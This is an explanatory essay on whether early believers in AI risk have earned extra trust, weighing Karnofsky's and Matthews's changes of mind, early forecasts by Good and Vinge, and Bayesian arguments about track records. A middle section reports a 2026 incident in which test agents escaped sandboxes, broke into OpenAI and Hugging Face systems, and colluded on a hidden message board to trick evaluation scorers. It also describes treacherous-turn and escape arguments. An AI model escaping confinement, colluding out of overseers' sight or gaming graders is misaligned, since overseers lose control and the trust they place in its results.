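# Having been early about AI risk as evidence of reliable judgment

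## The argument for trusting people who were early about AI

A small number of people said publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would be enormously important, and possibly disastrous, years before most computer scientists took the idea seriously. Some observers now argue that these people have shown good judgment and so deserve more trust than others on open questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is and how to prevent it. This argument helped bring one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety work into the field, and in 2026 a former sceptic described it as perhaps the main lesson of having been wrong.

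In this debate, "AI risk" means harm on the scale of a whole civilisation, and only secondarily the everyday mistakes of current software. The worst of it is called "existential" risk. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, uses that word for human extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It describes several ways this could happen: systems much smarter than people might pursue goals of their own, a small group might use AI to seize power, or AI might make weapons such as engineered pathogens far easier to obtain. Much of the early writing concerned the first of these and the value alignment problem behind it, which is that nothing guarantees that a very capable system's objectives will match human values.

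An early believer is someone who said publicly, when few agreed, that advanced AI would be very important or dangerous. The date matters because fewer people agreed in 2007 than in 2016. Credence is how strongly someone believes a claim, given as a probability from 0 to 100%. For example, in a 2022 forecasting tournament reported by 80,000 Hours, AI specialists had a credence of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people chosen for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments, had a credence of 0.38%. Deference means moving one's own view toward another person's because that person holds it, as when a patient takes a drug on a doctor's word rather than because the trials convinced them. A track record is all of a person's past predictions that others can check, including the failures, so one famous success is at most one entry in it.

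### Karnofsky in 2016

The fullest early statement of the argument comes from Holden Karnofsky, who had resisted it for most of a decade. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and later Open Philanthropy, a large funder closely tied to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Karnofsky (2016) announced his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and explained it step by step in a much longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

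Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about AI risk in 2007, when acquaintances introduced him to the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Extremely powerful AI seemed possible in principle, and he saw no reason to assume that it would be friendly. But he held back because almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI. He considered this the most important fact about the institute and inferred that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. By 2012 he thought he knew the main one, which was that MIRI seemed to assume future AI would act as an "agent", pursuing goals in the world, whereas he expected that engineers could build "tools" and leave the acting to people.

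Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked on machine learning. Most of their colleagues had no interest in MIRI's questions or feared looking unserious, and did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing those questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the following year. Karnofsky would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it, but it drew a great deal of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used Karnofsky's own distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments. He concluded that no academic field specialised in AI risk, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought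 harder about it than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

Karnofsky now saw "genuine early insight" in what had looked like a "strange obsession", and thought the effective altruism community "was early to highlight an important issue". Between 2013 and 2015, Open Philanthropy had also compared possible causes by how important, neglected and tractable they were, and most of the ones that excited effective altruists did well, including farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. For both reasons, he raised his estimate of how well the community's excitement "predicts what I will find promising after more investigation".

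Karnofsky's claim was that the community's excitement predicted his own later opinion. By 2016 AI had not done anything to show whether the people worried about its dangers were right. He had seen informed people come to share the worry, and the objections he had waited for never arrived. This is evidence that the idea deserved a hearing, but weaker evidence that it was true. The longer Open Philanthropy document calls the matter "far from a settled case" and acknowledges that his changing social circle played some part, though he thought it a relatively minor one. (He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group in Oxford.) His extra trust was also limited. He would give more weight to arguments that the relevant effective altruists were taking up, and would look into "wacky" ideas sooner than before, but he remained unwilling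 to bet on any idea that he had not investigated.

### Credit claimed, and credit declined

Yudkowsky has made the same kind of claim on his own behalf. In an online exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about how abruptly AI would take off, he wrote that his early judgments of how important artificial general intelligence would be had held up better than those of early effective altruists outside his own circle. He gave similar credit to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, for predicting that deep learning would work at all, and to Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, for predicting that making language models bigger would keep producing gains. He urged Christiano to earn standing in the same way, by making bold predictions about the next five years. A critic replied that remembered successes were far too open to interpretation to amount to a forecasting record.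 Yudkowsky's list also gave no total number of predictions, which is needed to work out how often he was right.

80,000 Hours makes more limited use of having been early. It tells readers that it has argued since 2016 that AI could pose catastrophic risks, and so is not merely reacting to the excitement after ChatGPT's release in 2022. It also lists much older warnings, from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, but says it does not take any of them as strong evidence for existential risk, since even extremely smart people have held erroneous beliefs about the future. It uses the dates only to answer the charge that worry about AI is a fad. They are enough for that, because a concern that predates the boom cannot be a product of it, though it could still be mistaken.

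### Matthews in 2026

In the summer of 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference at Google's campus in Mountain View and came away worried, as the full title of his Vox article says. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) carries the article's opening. Matthews complained that a movement once mostly about global poverty was "becoming more and more about funding computer science research" to head off an AI apocalypse. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, Hutchinson and a co-author (2015) replied for the Centre for Effective Altruism that the people focused on AI were a minority and that "it is worth taking their arguments seriously".

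In *The AI people have been right a lot*, an essay that appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 April, Matthews (2026) calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong in 2015 to dismiss the idea that AI might improve quickly and remake social and economic life. He does not blame himself for failing to adopt anyone's exact assessment of the danger, and he points out that the people concerned about AI whom he met that year disagreed with one another and still do. But they were all open to the idea he dismissed, and he now thinks they were right to be.

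He explains his earlier dismissal much as Karnofsky does. He had thought that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for the shock. None of that was happening, so he took the small number of worried people as evidence against the concern. He also disliked anything that sounded like futurism, and he suspects that much of academia does too. Both men had assumed that respectable institutions were silent because they had good reason not to worry, and both later decided that those institutions had not looked into the question.

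Matthews then turns from the subject to the people, writing that "maybe the most important" change is that he now trusts this particular community "much, much more". He calls this "a blunt heuristic". In support, he cites the later careers of several people he met in 2015 and some recent forecasts by members of the same circle. He also concedes that speculation about the far future has gone badly wrong elsewhere.

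The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, another former sceptic, recalls in *On being wrong about AI* that once he saw the empirical case for a revolution in generative AI, sometime during the pandemic, he "updated, hard", and accepted a post at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety. The evidence of the systems themselves persuaded him. Matthews saw the same progress and also changed his mind about the technology, but he changed his mind about whom to believe as well. That second change needs its own argument because it does not follow automatically from the first.

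### Who is speaking

Most of these witnesses have some stake in the group they are vouching for. Matthews discloses in the essay that he works for the funder he once profiled, Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the change to its present name on 18 November 2025, and Matthews joined the following month, according to Coefficient Giving's *Dylan Matthews*. He works on grants for abundance and economic growth, not AI.

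Karnofsky's ties are closer. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. He is married to Amodei, and *Holden Karnofsky*, a note from METR, which he once advised, discloses that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. None of this bears directly on what he wrote in 2016, since Anthropic's founders did not leave OpenAI until late 2020. But he already counted himself part of the effective altruism community when he vouched for its foresight. 80,000 Hours exists to steer people into work on the problems it ranks highest, the first of which is AI.

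Interests like these would matter little if people were only offering an argument about AI, because a reader can check an argument whoever makes it. They matter more when people ask for trust, because a reader who defers gives up some of that checking and so has to care more about why the other person might be wrong.

### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets the reasoning out in full. Put together from what they do say, it runs as follows.

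1. Certain people were early: they said publicly that advanced AI would be very important or dangerous when few others agreed.
2. Events have borne them out.
3. People with good judgment are likelier than others to be right early about something like this.
4. The same judgment applies to later questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is and what to do about it.
5. So their views on those later questions deserve extra credence.

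The fifth premise depends on the other four, and whatever a reader does in response to the argument depends on the fifth. A reader can reject the argument at any of these steps. Matthews notes that two of his examples, the philosopher Amanda Askell and the programmer Buck Shlegeris, were not yet working full-time on AI safety in 2015, so even his list of people who were early needs some care. The vindication he describes is mostly about how important AI has become, and a person can accept all of it while thinking the chance of catastrophe is small. Being right also doesn't settle whether the early believers acted well. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, agrees that they were right and asks whether being right led them to help build the thing they feared.

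Premise 3 can be true even if most good judges missed AI, as long as bad judges were less likely still to be right about it. It is false if something unrelated to judgment, such as a taste for science fiction, made good and bad judges about equally likely to be early.

Premise 4 can be read in two ways, and the writers shift between them. Karnofsky trusted the community on AI mainly because of the effort its members had put in. He thought successful machine learning researchers were often too busy to reflect on long-term risk, or had shaped their habits of mind around their core work, while people at MIRI and elsewhere had spent years thinking about it. Such effort should improve judgment on neighbouring questions about AI, but hardly at all on, say, macroeconomics. Matthews has something more like general talent in mind when he says that the community contains people "startlingly good at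 predicting the future". If he is right, the community should be trusted on many more subjects, but his claim is also larger and harder to support.

### Listening and adopting

Giving the early believers "extra credence" can mean very little or a great deal. The weak conclusion is that one should hear them out and stop treating the strangeness of a claim as a refutation of it. The strong conclusion is that one should adopt their probabilities, or move most of the way toward them.

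The trust described in these texts often sounds stronger than it is in practice. Matthews trusts the community "much, much more", yet he still responds with extreme scepticism when someone from it predicts economic growth of 30% a year. He says he would have dismissed the prediction outright in 2015. He still does not think that outcome is the likeliest one, or expect AI-directed robot factories in the desert anytime soon, but he "will listen" if somebody presents a case for them. Karnofsky's extra hours of investigation are a similarly modest response.

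The case for listening to people who were early about AI depends little on whether they have unusually good judgment. Listening takes some time, but little is lost if they turn out to be mistaken. 80,000 Hours holds that even a 10% chance of a very rapid transformation would be worth preparing for. Anyone who agrees has a reason to listen to the people who have thought about the problem longest.

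Adopting the early believers' numbers is harder. Suppose someone shares the superforecasters' credence of 0.38% and is considering a roughly eightfold increase to 3%, the specialists' figure, because of who holds it. How far they should move depends on how much better the specialists' judgment is, which requires roughly quantifying premises 3 and 4. The early believers also don't share a single number. The people Matthews met in 2015 disagreed about AI's dangers, in many cases widely, and they still do. A reader who wants to adopt the early believers' probability of catastrophe would first have to choose one of them, and knowing that they were early does not help with that choice.

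## What early believers were early about

The case for trusting early believers assumes that events have borne them out. Events have confirmed some of what they predicted, contradicted some of it and left the rest open, so the assumption has to be checked one prediction at a time. People who call someone "early about AI" may mean any of five claims:

1. Advanced AI will matter enormously.
2. It will improve fast.
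3. It may escape human control, perhaps for good.
4. This will happen by a certain date.
5. People need to adopt a certain remedy.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone might expect AI to transform the economy within twenty years and see no danger in it, while someone else might think the danger is real but centuries away. The early believers held very different combinations of these claims.

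### Who claimed what

Alan Turing, who worked out much of the theory behind the modern computer, raised the question of control in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. He assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He thought they would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He spent only a few lines on this and suggested no way to prevent it.

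I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War, proposed a mechanism by which machine intelligence could keep increasing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He was right about neural networks, but the century ended without such a machine.

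Good also claimed, at the start of his paper, that human survival depends on building the machine early, because he hoped that a better mind could solve problems such as the nuclear arms race. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat describes a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". By then Good thought that international competition would keep people from stopping a takeover by machines. Anyone who had deferred to him in 1965 would therefore have tried to speed up the development of a machine he later feared.

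The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made all five claims in one paper, *Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, perhaps "in the blink of an eye", and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought nobody could confine such an intelligence. If it thought a million times faster than the people confining it, it would have years of its own time to plan an escape. Rules strict enough to hold it would also make it less capable, so competition would favour versions without them. He considered human extinction possible and wasn't sure it was the most frightening outcome. Because he did not believe that even terrified governments could stop the process, he suggested putting more effort into "intelligence amplification", which means using computers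 to make people smarter, though he admitted that some of those projects looked scary too.

In the 1990s and 2000s, much of the discussion took place on internet mailing lists. Some participants were Extropians, members of a futurist movement whose 1995 predictions for specific dates went badly wrong. Yudkowsky took part, as did the computer engineer Wei Dai. In a comment on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Dai recalls that people then wanted to create a "singleton", a single authority in charge of the world. He says they thought one AI would probably race ahead of the rest, and feared that a world of many competing AIs would end badly whatever anyone did. Yudkowsky sketched one version of the singleton, in which an AI would in effect replace the laws of physics with a safer set of rules.

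Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) used this material to argue, at length and with care, that catastrophe was likely unless somebody solved the alignment problem first. At the conference Matthews attended a year later, Bostrom, Russell, Elon Musk and Nate Soares of MIRI discussed AI takeover on the main panel. But Matthews now credits the people he met there with a much milder view, that AI would be important and develop quickly, and that working out how to adapt was among the most important things anyone could do. This view includes no date and doesn't commit anyone to believing that AI would escape control.

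Early believers gave contradictory advice. Good wanted to build the machine quickly, Vinge thought nobody could prevent it, and Yudkowsky's circle hoped to put a carefully designed AI in charge of everything. Nothing that had happened by October 2026 showed which advice was sound.

### Importance and speed

The claims about importance and speed have held up best. In the summer of 2015 nobody had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI did not exist. In his 2026 essay Matthews put that year's investment in AI infrastructure on track for $650–700 billion. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours or minutes that a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released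 in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. (A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly changes the picture.)

Many informed people had thought this kind of growth absurd. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls sceptics who granted that AI might be dangerous if somebody could "magically" get billions of dollars of computing power, scale the systems up a thousandfold and stop them from making things up. He writes that their whole case depended on the word "magically", and that companies then got the money by ordinary means. Matthews likewise notes that even most computer scientists did not foresee how far scaling would go. So the early believers were right to disagree with the mainstream on this point.

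It is less clear how large a change "enormously" means. Good and Vinge meant a runaway process that would leave human intelligence far behind, and that has not happened as of late 2026. AI has become a very large industry and is improving remarkably fast. That vindicates the people Matthews met in 2015, who claimed only that something huge was possible, but it falls well short of what Vinge predicted.

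### Control, and the break-in of July 2026

For most of this history nobody could test the claim about control, because no system was capable enough to escape. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models find and exploit security flaws, using computers it had tried to seal off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got past those barriers and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI calls these actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

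Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents were involved, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Many of their messages were about test problems that could not be solved honestly and ways to trick the program that scored the answers. The investigators concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mostly an attempt to learn how that program worked. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

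Early believers had warned for years about something close to this. They said the danger did not depend on malice, because a system pursuing a harmless objective may take access and resources that nobody gave it, since they are useful. In July, pursuing a better test score was enough to lead to this behavior. Karnofsky's old hope that engineers would build tools and leave the acting to people also looks weaker, since the companies now build agents on purpose.

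Some details make the case less striking. OpenAI had assigned the models to hack and had reduced their safeguards for that purpose, which made trouble more likely. The company was also negligent in ordinary ways. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. Early believers can fairly answer that they expected negligence. The outside review was also brief. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that the investigators used an OpenAI model to analyse thousands of pages of transcripts and could not rule out that it had misled them.

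Even with those reservations, the break-in is good evidence that capable AI systems can escape their operators' control. It is much weaker evidence that they could cause extinction. In July, some agents did forbidden things on some computers for several days, whereas the argument for extinction involves systems that nobody can stop, anywhere, ever. To get that far, AI systems would need physical means such as factories, robots or weapons, and would have to defeat every attempt to shut them down. The published accounts of the July incident describe neither.

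Incidents like this one would very probably occur both on the way to an AI catastrophe and in a future where companies learn from each failure and tighten their controls until the systems are safe. They are therefore weak evidence about which future to expect, but they do count against the view that AI systems will stay where engineers put them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives the incident much more weight. Platformer quotes her as writing that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the cheating on tests that researchers had known about six months earlier, so the speed of the change is a large part of her point. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* she calls it possibly the clearest warning shot people will ever get. Unlike most of her critics, she has seen the transcripts. But she used to run the technical AI safety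 programme at what is now Coefficient Giving, and Matthews names her as one of the community's good forecasters, so someone deciding whether to trust that community cannot use her reading as an outside check on it. The meaning of her percentage also depends on what still separates the incident from a takeover. If that is mostly capability, the recent pace suggests that the rest won't take long. If it includes physical power and the reactions of frightened governments, it is hard to say what halfway would mean.

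The claim about extinction remains open and is unusually hard to score. If it comes true, nobody will be left to recognise that the early believers were right, and until then they can say that it is still to come. Academics still argue about it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, analyse objections that scholars such as Timnit Gebru have made in the popular media.

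### Right for reasons later given up

The July incident also fits some of the early arguments better than others. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. The July agents broke out while they were still weak enough for people to catch them, which looks more like a later account in which the danger grows more gradually.

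In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, described how the arguments had changed. He found that the early argument, above all in *Superintelligence*, was that the danger came from the alignment problem and that an existential catastrophe was likely. It rested on the assumption of a "discontinuity" (a sudden jump to superintelligence).

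Three steps in this argument depend on the sudden jump and would need other support without it. If one system leaps far ahead of all the others, it can gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to overrule everybody else. The leap also leaves people no time to learn by trial and error. Finally, it makes a treacherous turn plausible, because if progress were gradual, people would see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail.

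By 2019, prominent people had dropped parts of the argument. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace no longer relied on a sudden jump in AI capabilities but kept the alignment problem. In their version, misaligned AI systems spread through the economy until human values gradually cease to matter, though Adamczewski could not tell whether they would call this an existential catastrophe. Others dropped the alignment problem and worried instead that people would misuse AI, that AI would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would wear away what people value. Adamczewski thought these later arguments were generally less detailed than the early ones, and that the harms unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale.

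At a conference in 2019, Ngo counted at least six separate reasons for caring about AI safety. He thought this variety was weak evidence against the quality of the arguments, even though more arguments for a claim usually make it more likely to be true. He wrote that when a field keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons, "that's a warning sign for motivated cognition", or reasoning toward a belief one already wants to hold.

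A correct conclusion is some evidence of good judgment even if the argument for it was later abandoned. Doctors once told people to avoid marshes because they thought bad air caused malaria. The advice was good, and the doctors had noticed something real, since people who lived near marshes did fall ill. But this didn't show that they understood the disease, and patients would have been wrong to trust them about the cure. Early believers in AI risk deserve similar credit if they sensed that AI would be important and hard to control but were wrong about how the trouble would arise.

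How much credit early believers lose depends on the claim. The beliefs that AI will matter and that it will improve fast don't depend on a sudden jump. But Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe was likely did depend on one, as did the advice to solve alignment beforehand because there would be no second chance. Someone who no longer expects a jump but still holds those two views needs new reasons for them, and can't cite AI's importance today as support.

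It also matters who changed their mind. Ngo offered three explanations for the shift. Newcomers might have joined because of the old arguments, then disagreed with them and found their own. Some of the original believers might have changed their views. Or readers might have misunderstood the original believers, who had stressed some of their reasons more than others. If newcomers improved the arguments, part of the credit belongs to people who came later. If the original believers revised their views, they showed that they could learn, but their first judgment rested partly on something they now reject. If readers misunderstood them, the shift doesn't count against their early judgment.

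Dai argued for something close to the last of these. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had worried early on about flaws in human values and judgment, and that fear of many competing AIs had been one reason for wanting a singleton. Both concerns sound like "new" arguments from 2019. Dai thought the remark about changing reasons was unfair to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others who had been there from the start. Ngo replied that he had meant to assess the field as a whole. Another commenter suggested that people had stopped relying on the intelligence explosion because they no longer needed it. Once narrow AI systems began to succeed, it seemed possible to build something dangerous piece by piece, without first building a machine that would do most of the work. People can drop an assumption they no longer need without having found the argument false.

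There is other evidence of overlap. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* describes one argument, that highly competent AI systems with the wrong goals would come to direct the future, and lists favourable discussions of it by Bostrom in 2014, Christiano in 2021, Cotra in 2023 and Yudkowsky in 2024. Ngo later came to see several of his six arguments as parts of a single one he calls the "second species" argument, that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and might lose that position to something more intelligent still. A reader of Adamczewski added that many people moved by the idea of a sudden jump had always given it less than an even chance and prepared for it because the stakes were so high, so gradual progress does not refute them.

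The critics are therefore wrong if they mean that the early believers swapped one rationale for another to save a favourite conclusion. They have a better case on probability. People who agree that a powerful and misaligned AI would be dangerous can still disagree widely about how likely it is, and dropping the argument for a sudden jump does affect that estimate. Abandoned arguments can also return. In 2019 Ngo observed less concern about AI systems that improve themselves, but how to train systems that may take part in that process is one of the main subjects of Cotra's 2026 interview.

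### When it would happen

Early believers did worst at predicting dates. The machine Good expected did not arrive in the twentieth century. Vinge named specific years because AI enthusiasts had been saying for three decades that such machines were thirty years away. He deserves some credit for that, but the period he gave runs to the end of 2030, so his forecast can't be judged yet.

People often foresee a technology correctly but get its timing wrong. In *Timing Technology*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern revisits a 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, a research centre where people were already planning for something like smartphones and online video. Their expectations proved remarkably accurate, but very few of them got rich, because they were usually a few years too early or too late. People foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before the screens and processors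 were good enough. It is fairly easy to see that people will want a technology and that physics allows it, but its arrival date depends on bottlenecks such as the price of sensors and batteries, which visionaries don't control.

In 1970, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie wrote that most researchers polled the year before had expected human-level AI in 10 to 100 years, and that there was fair agreement that hardware was not the main obstacle. Gwern estimates that the computers of the time were too weak by a factor of at least a million. The researchers' forecast was nearly impossible to get wrong because its range was so wide, extending to 2069.

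A correct prediction still deserves some credit if its date was wrong. In 2015, Matthews would have done better to listen to someone whose date was off by ten years than to dismiss the subject. But a prediction without a date is easier to get right, because it can fail only if the thing never happens, so it should earn less credit. Not knowing the date also makes it harder to prepare, since people may spend years on safeguards for a kind of machine that nobody builds.

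*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post about past predictions of technology, suggests that futurists judged what was technically feasible far better than respectable opinion did, but often expected it too soon, and were no better than anyone else at predicting the long-term effects on society. These are its author's impressions, not the results of a systematic survey, and one commenter warned that it matters a great deal which old predictions one picks to study. If the impressions are right, the early believers' success so far is of a kind that futurists have often had. Whether AI will end in extinction depends partly on how societies respond to it, and futurists have no special record of success on questions like that.

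## What one correct early prediction shows about the person who made it

So far, the early believers have been right about how much AI would matter and how quickly it would improve. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows what we can infer from this about their judgment on other questions. The answer depends less on how impressive the prediction was than on how many people with ordinary or poor judgment made it too.

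### How many early believers are good judges

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, which is how common a trait is in the whole group. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that a person judges large, uncertain questions well, and the evidence is that they took AI seriously early.

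Suppose that 50 of 1,000 commentators are good judges, and that 20% of the good judges took AI seriously early, compared with 2% of the others. The early believers are then 10 good judges and 19 other people. Knowing only that someone was an early believer therefore raises the chance that they are a good judge from 5% to 34%, or 10 in 29. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio is 20% divided by 2%, or 10, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into odds of 10 to 19. This is a large increase from one fact, but most of the early believers still aren't good judges.

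Now suppose that 10% of the others were early because they liked dramatic ideas or had grown up on science fiction. That adds 95 people to the 10 good judges, so the chance that any one early believer is a good judge falls to 10 in 105, or 9.5%. Although the good judges behaved exactly as before, being early has lost most of its value as evidence of good judgment because so many other people were early for unrelated reasons.

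In both versions, 40 of the 50 good judges missed AI risk. In the first version, a person who was not early has a 4.1% chance of being a good judge (40 in 971), only slightly below the initial 5%. So missing the risk is very weak evidence of poor judgment, and a reader who consulted only early believers would ignore four-fifths of the good judges.

The effect is even smaller when we use it to decide whom to believe on the next question. Suppose good judges get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, and everyone else 55% of the time. A commentator picked at random will be right about 56% of the time. An early believer from the first version will be right 64% of the time, because 34% of them are good judges, and one from the second version only 57% of the time. An improvement of eight percentage points is useful, but one point is too small to act on.

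These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The results also depend on the base rate: if a fifth of the commentators were good judges to begin with, the same two likelihood ratios would raise the chance that an early believer is a good judge to 71% and 33%. Someone who already thinks highly of the early believers will therefore be more confident in their judgment after the success than a stranger would be, but part of that confidence comes from the earlier opinion.

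AI's rise affects which likelihood ratio is plausible. Good judges respond to real signs, and those signs were probably stronger in a world where AI was about to take off than in one where it was about to stall. Enthusiasts would have been excited in either world. If AI had stalled, fewer good judges would have seen reason to back it, so early belief would be weaker evidence of good judgment and could even be evidence against it.

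If each correct early call has a likelihood ratio of 10, two would raise the chance that someone is a good judge from 5% to 84%. With a ratio of 2 each, they would raise it only to 17%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if neither success made the other more likely, which is often not the case in careers. *Underdogs and one-hit wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2023) starts from the observation that success tends to increase the chances of future success. This weakens one of Matthews's reasons for trusting the community, the later careers of people he met in 2015. Someone who joined a tiny field just before it received enormous amounts of money would probably have risen in it even with ordinary judgment. Their career would then be partly a result of having been early, so counting both would count much of the same evidence twice.

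### Predictions and explanations after the fact

Since ChatGPT's release, many people have explained why AI was bound to take off. Early believers deserve more credit than these people, for a reason philosophers of science have examined closely.

Patrick Maher illustrated the value of advance prediction in 1988 with a coin. One person correctly predicts 99 tosses, then forecasts the hundredth. Another waits to see the 99 results, copies them down and then forecasts the hundredth. Both lists fit the known results equally well, but almost anyone would trust the first person about the last toss. That person's success suggests a reliable way of predicting tosses, while anyone can copy results. Roger White and Eric Barnes also trace the advantage to the predictor. White argues that a correct prediction is evidence that the person arrived at the theory in a way that tends to lead to true ones.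 Barnes stresses the background beliefs that led the person to endorse the theory. In each case the early date is evidence about the person's methods, and the argument for trusting early believers depends on that.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober added another reason, which concerns the theory more directly. A theory built after the data are in can "overfit" them, meaning it reproduces accidents in the data along with the underlying pattern. A curve that bends to pass through every point on a graph will usually predict the next point worse than a simple line that misses most of them slightly. A person who predicted the data can't have overfitted them, since the data did not yet exist. Someone who explains them afterwards may have, though there is no longer a reason to suspect this if the explanation is clearly simple.

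Maher's first person had 99 successes, however, and almost any guesser has an even chance of getting one toss right. Foreseeing AI's importance in 2007 was harder than calling a coin toss, but for most early believers it was still a single success, on a question with only one other answer, that nothing much would happen. People also get the advantage only for what they said at the time, so someone who was early with an old argument for danger doesn't earn extra credit for a newer one.

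### Why a correct extreme forecast can be a bad sign

In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States was heading for a housing bust and a nasty recession. People first dismissed him as a crank, then soon treated him as a prophet. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) lists some of his next predictions. In October 2008 he expected hundreds of hedge funds to fail and the government to close the markets for a week or two, which didn't happen. In January 2009 he said oil would stay below $40 all year, and it finished just under $80. In March he said the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, would fall below 600 that year, and it ended the year above 1,115. Keohane chose these failures to make a point, so they are not a full track record, but they match a pattern that two business school professors had found in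 a larger group of forecasters.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that a correct prediction of an extreme event may indicate poor forecasting ability. They derived this from a formal model and compared it with two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who takes all the available information into account will seldom predict one. Forecasters who rely on gut instinct, or who overreact to a striking signal, will predict them much more often and so will correctly predict more of them. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports Fang's warning that "forecasters of the year" awards could go to "a procession of cranks".

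A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose inflation typically differs from its long-run average by about one percentage point (it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point). Two forecasters see the same clue about next year's figure, and the clue is typically off by about one point too. Half of the variation in such clues is noise, so the best forecast is half as far from the average as the clue suggests. If the clue points to inflation four points above average, a careful forecaster predicts two points above, while an excitable one takes the clue at face value and predicts four.

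Inflation counts as extreme here if it is more than two points above average, which happens in about one year out of 44. The excitable forecaster predicts 63% of extreme years, and the careful one only 6%. The likelihood ratio for good judgment in Bayes' rule is therefore roughly a tenth, so a correct call makes it less likely that the person who made it is careful. If the two types are equally common, about ten out of every eleven people who correctly predicted an extreme year are excitable. Yet the excitable forecaster's typical error over all years is about 40% larger than the careful one's, and only 18% of their predictions of an extreme year come true, compared with about 61% of the careful forecaster's.

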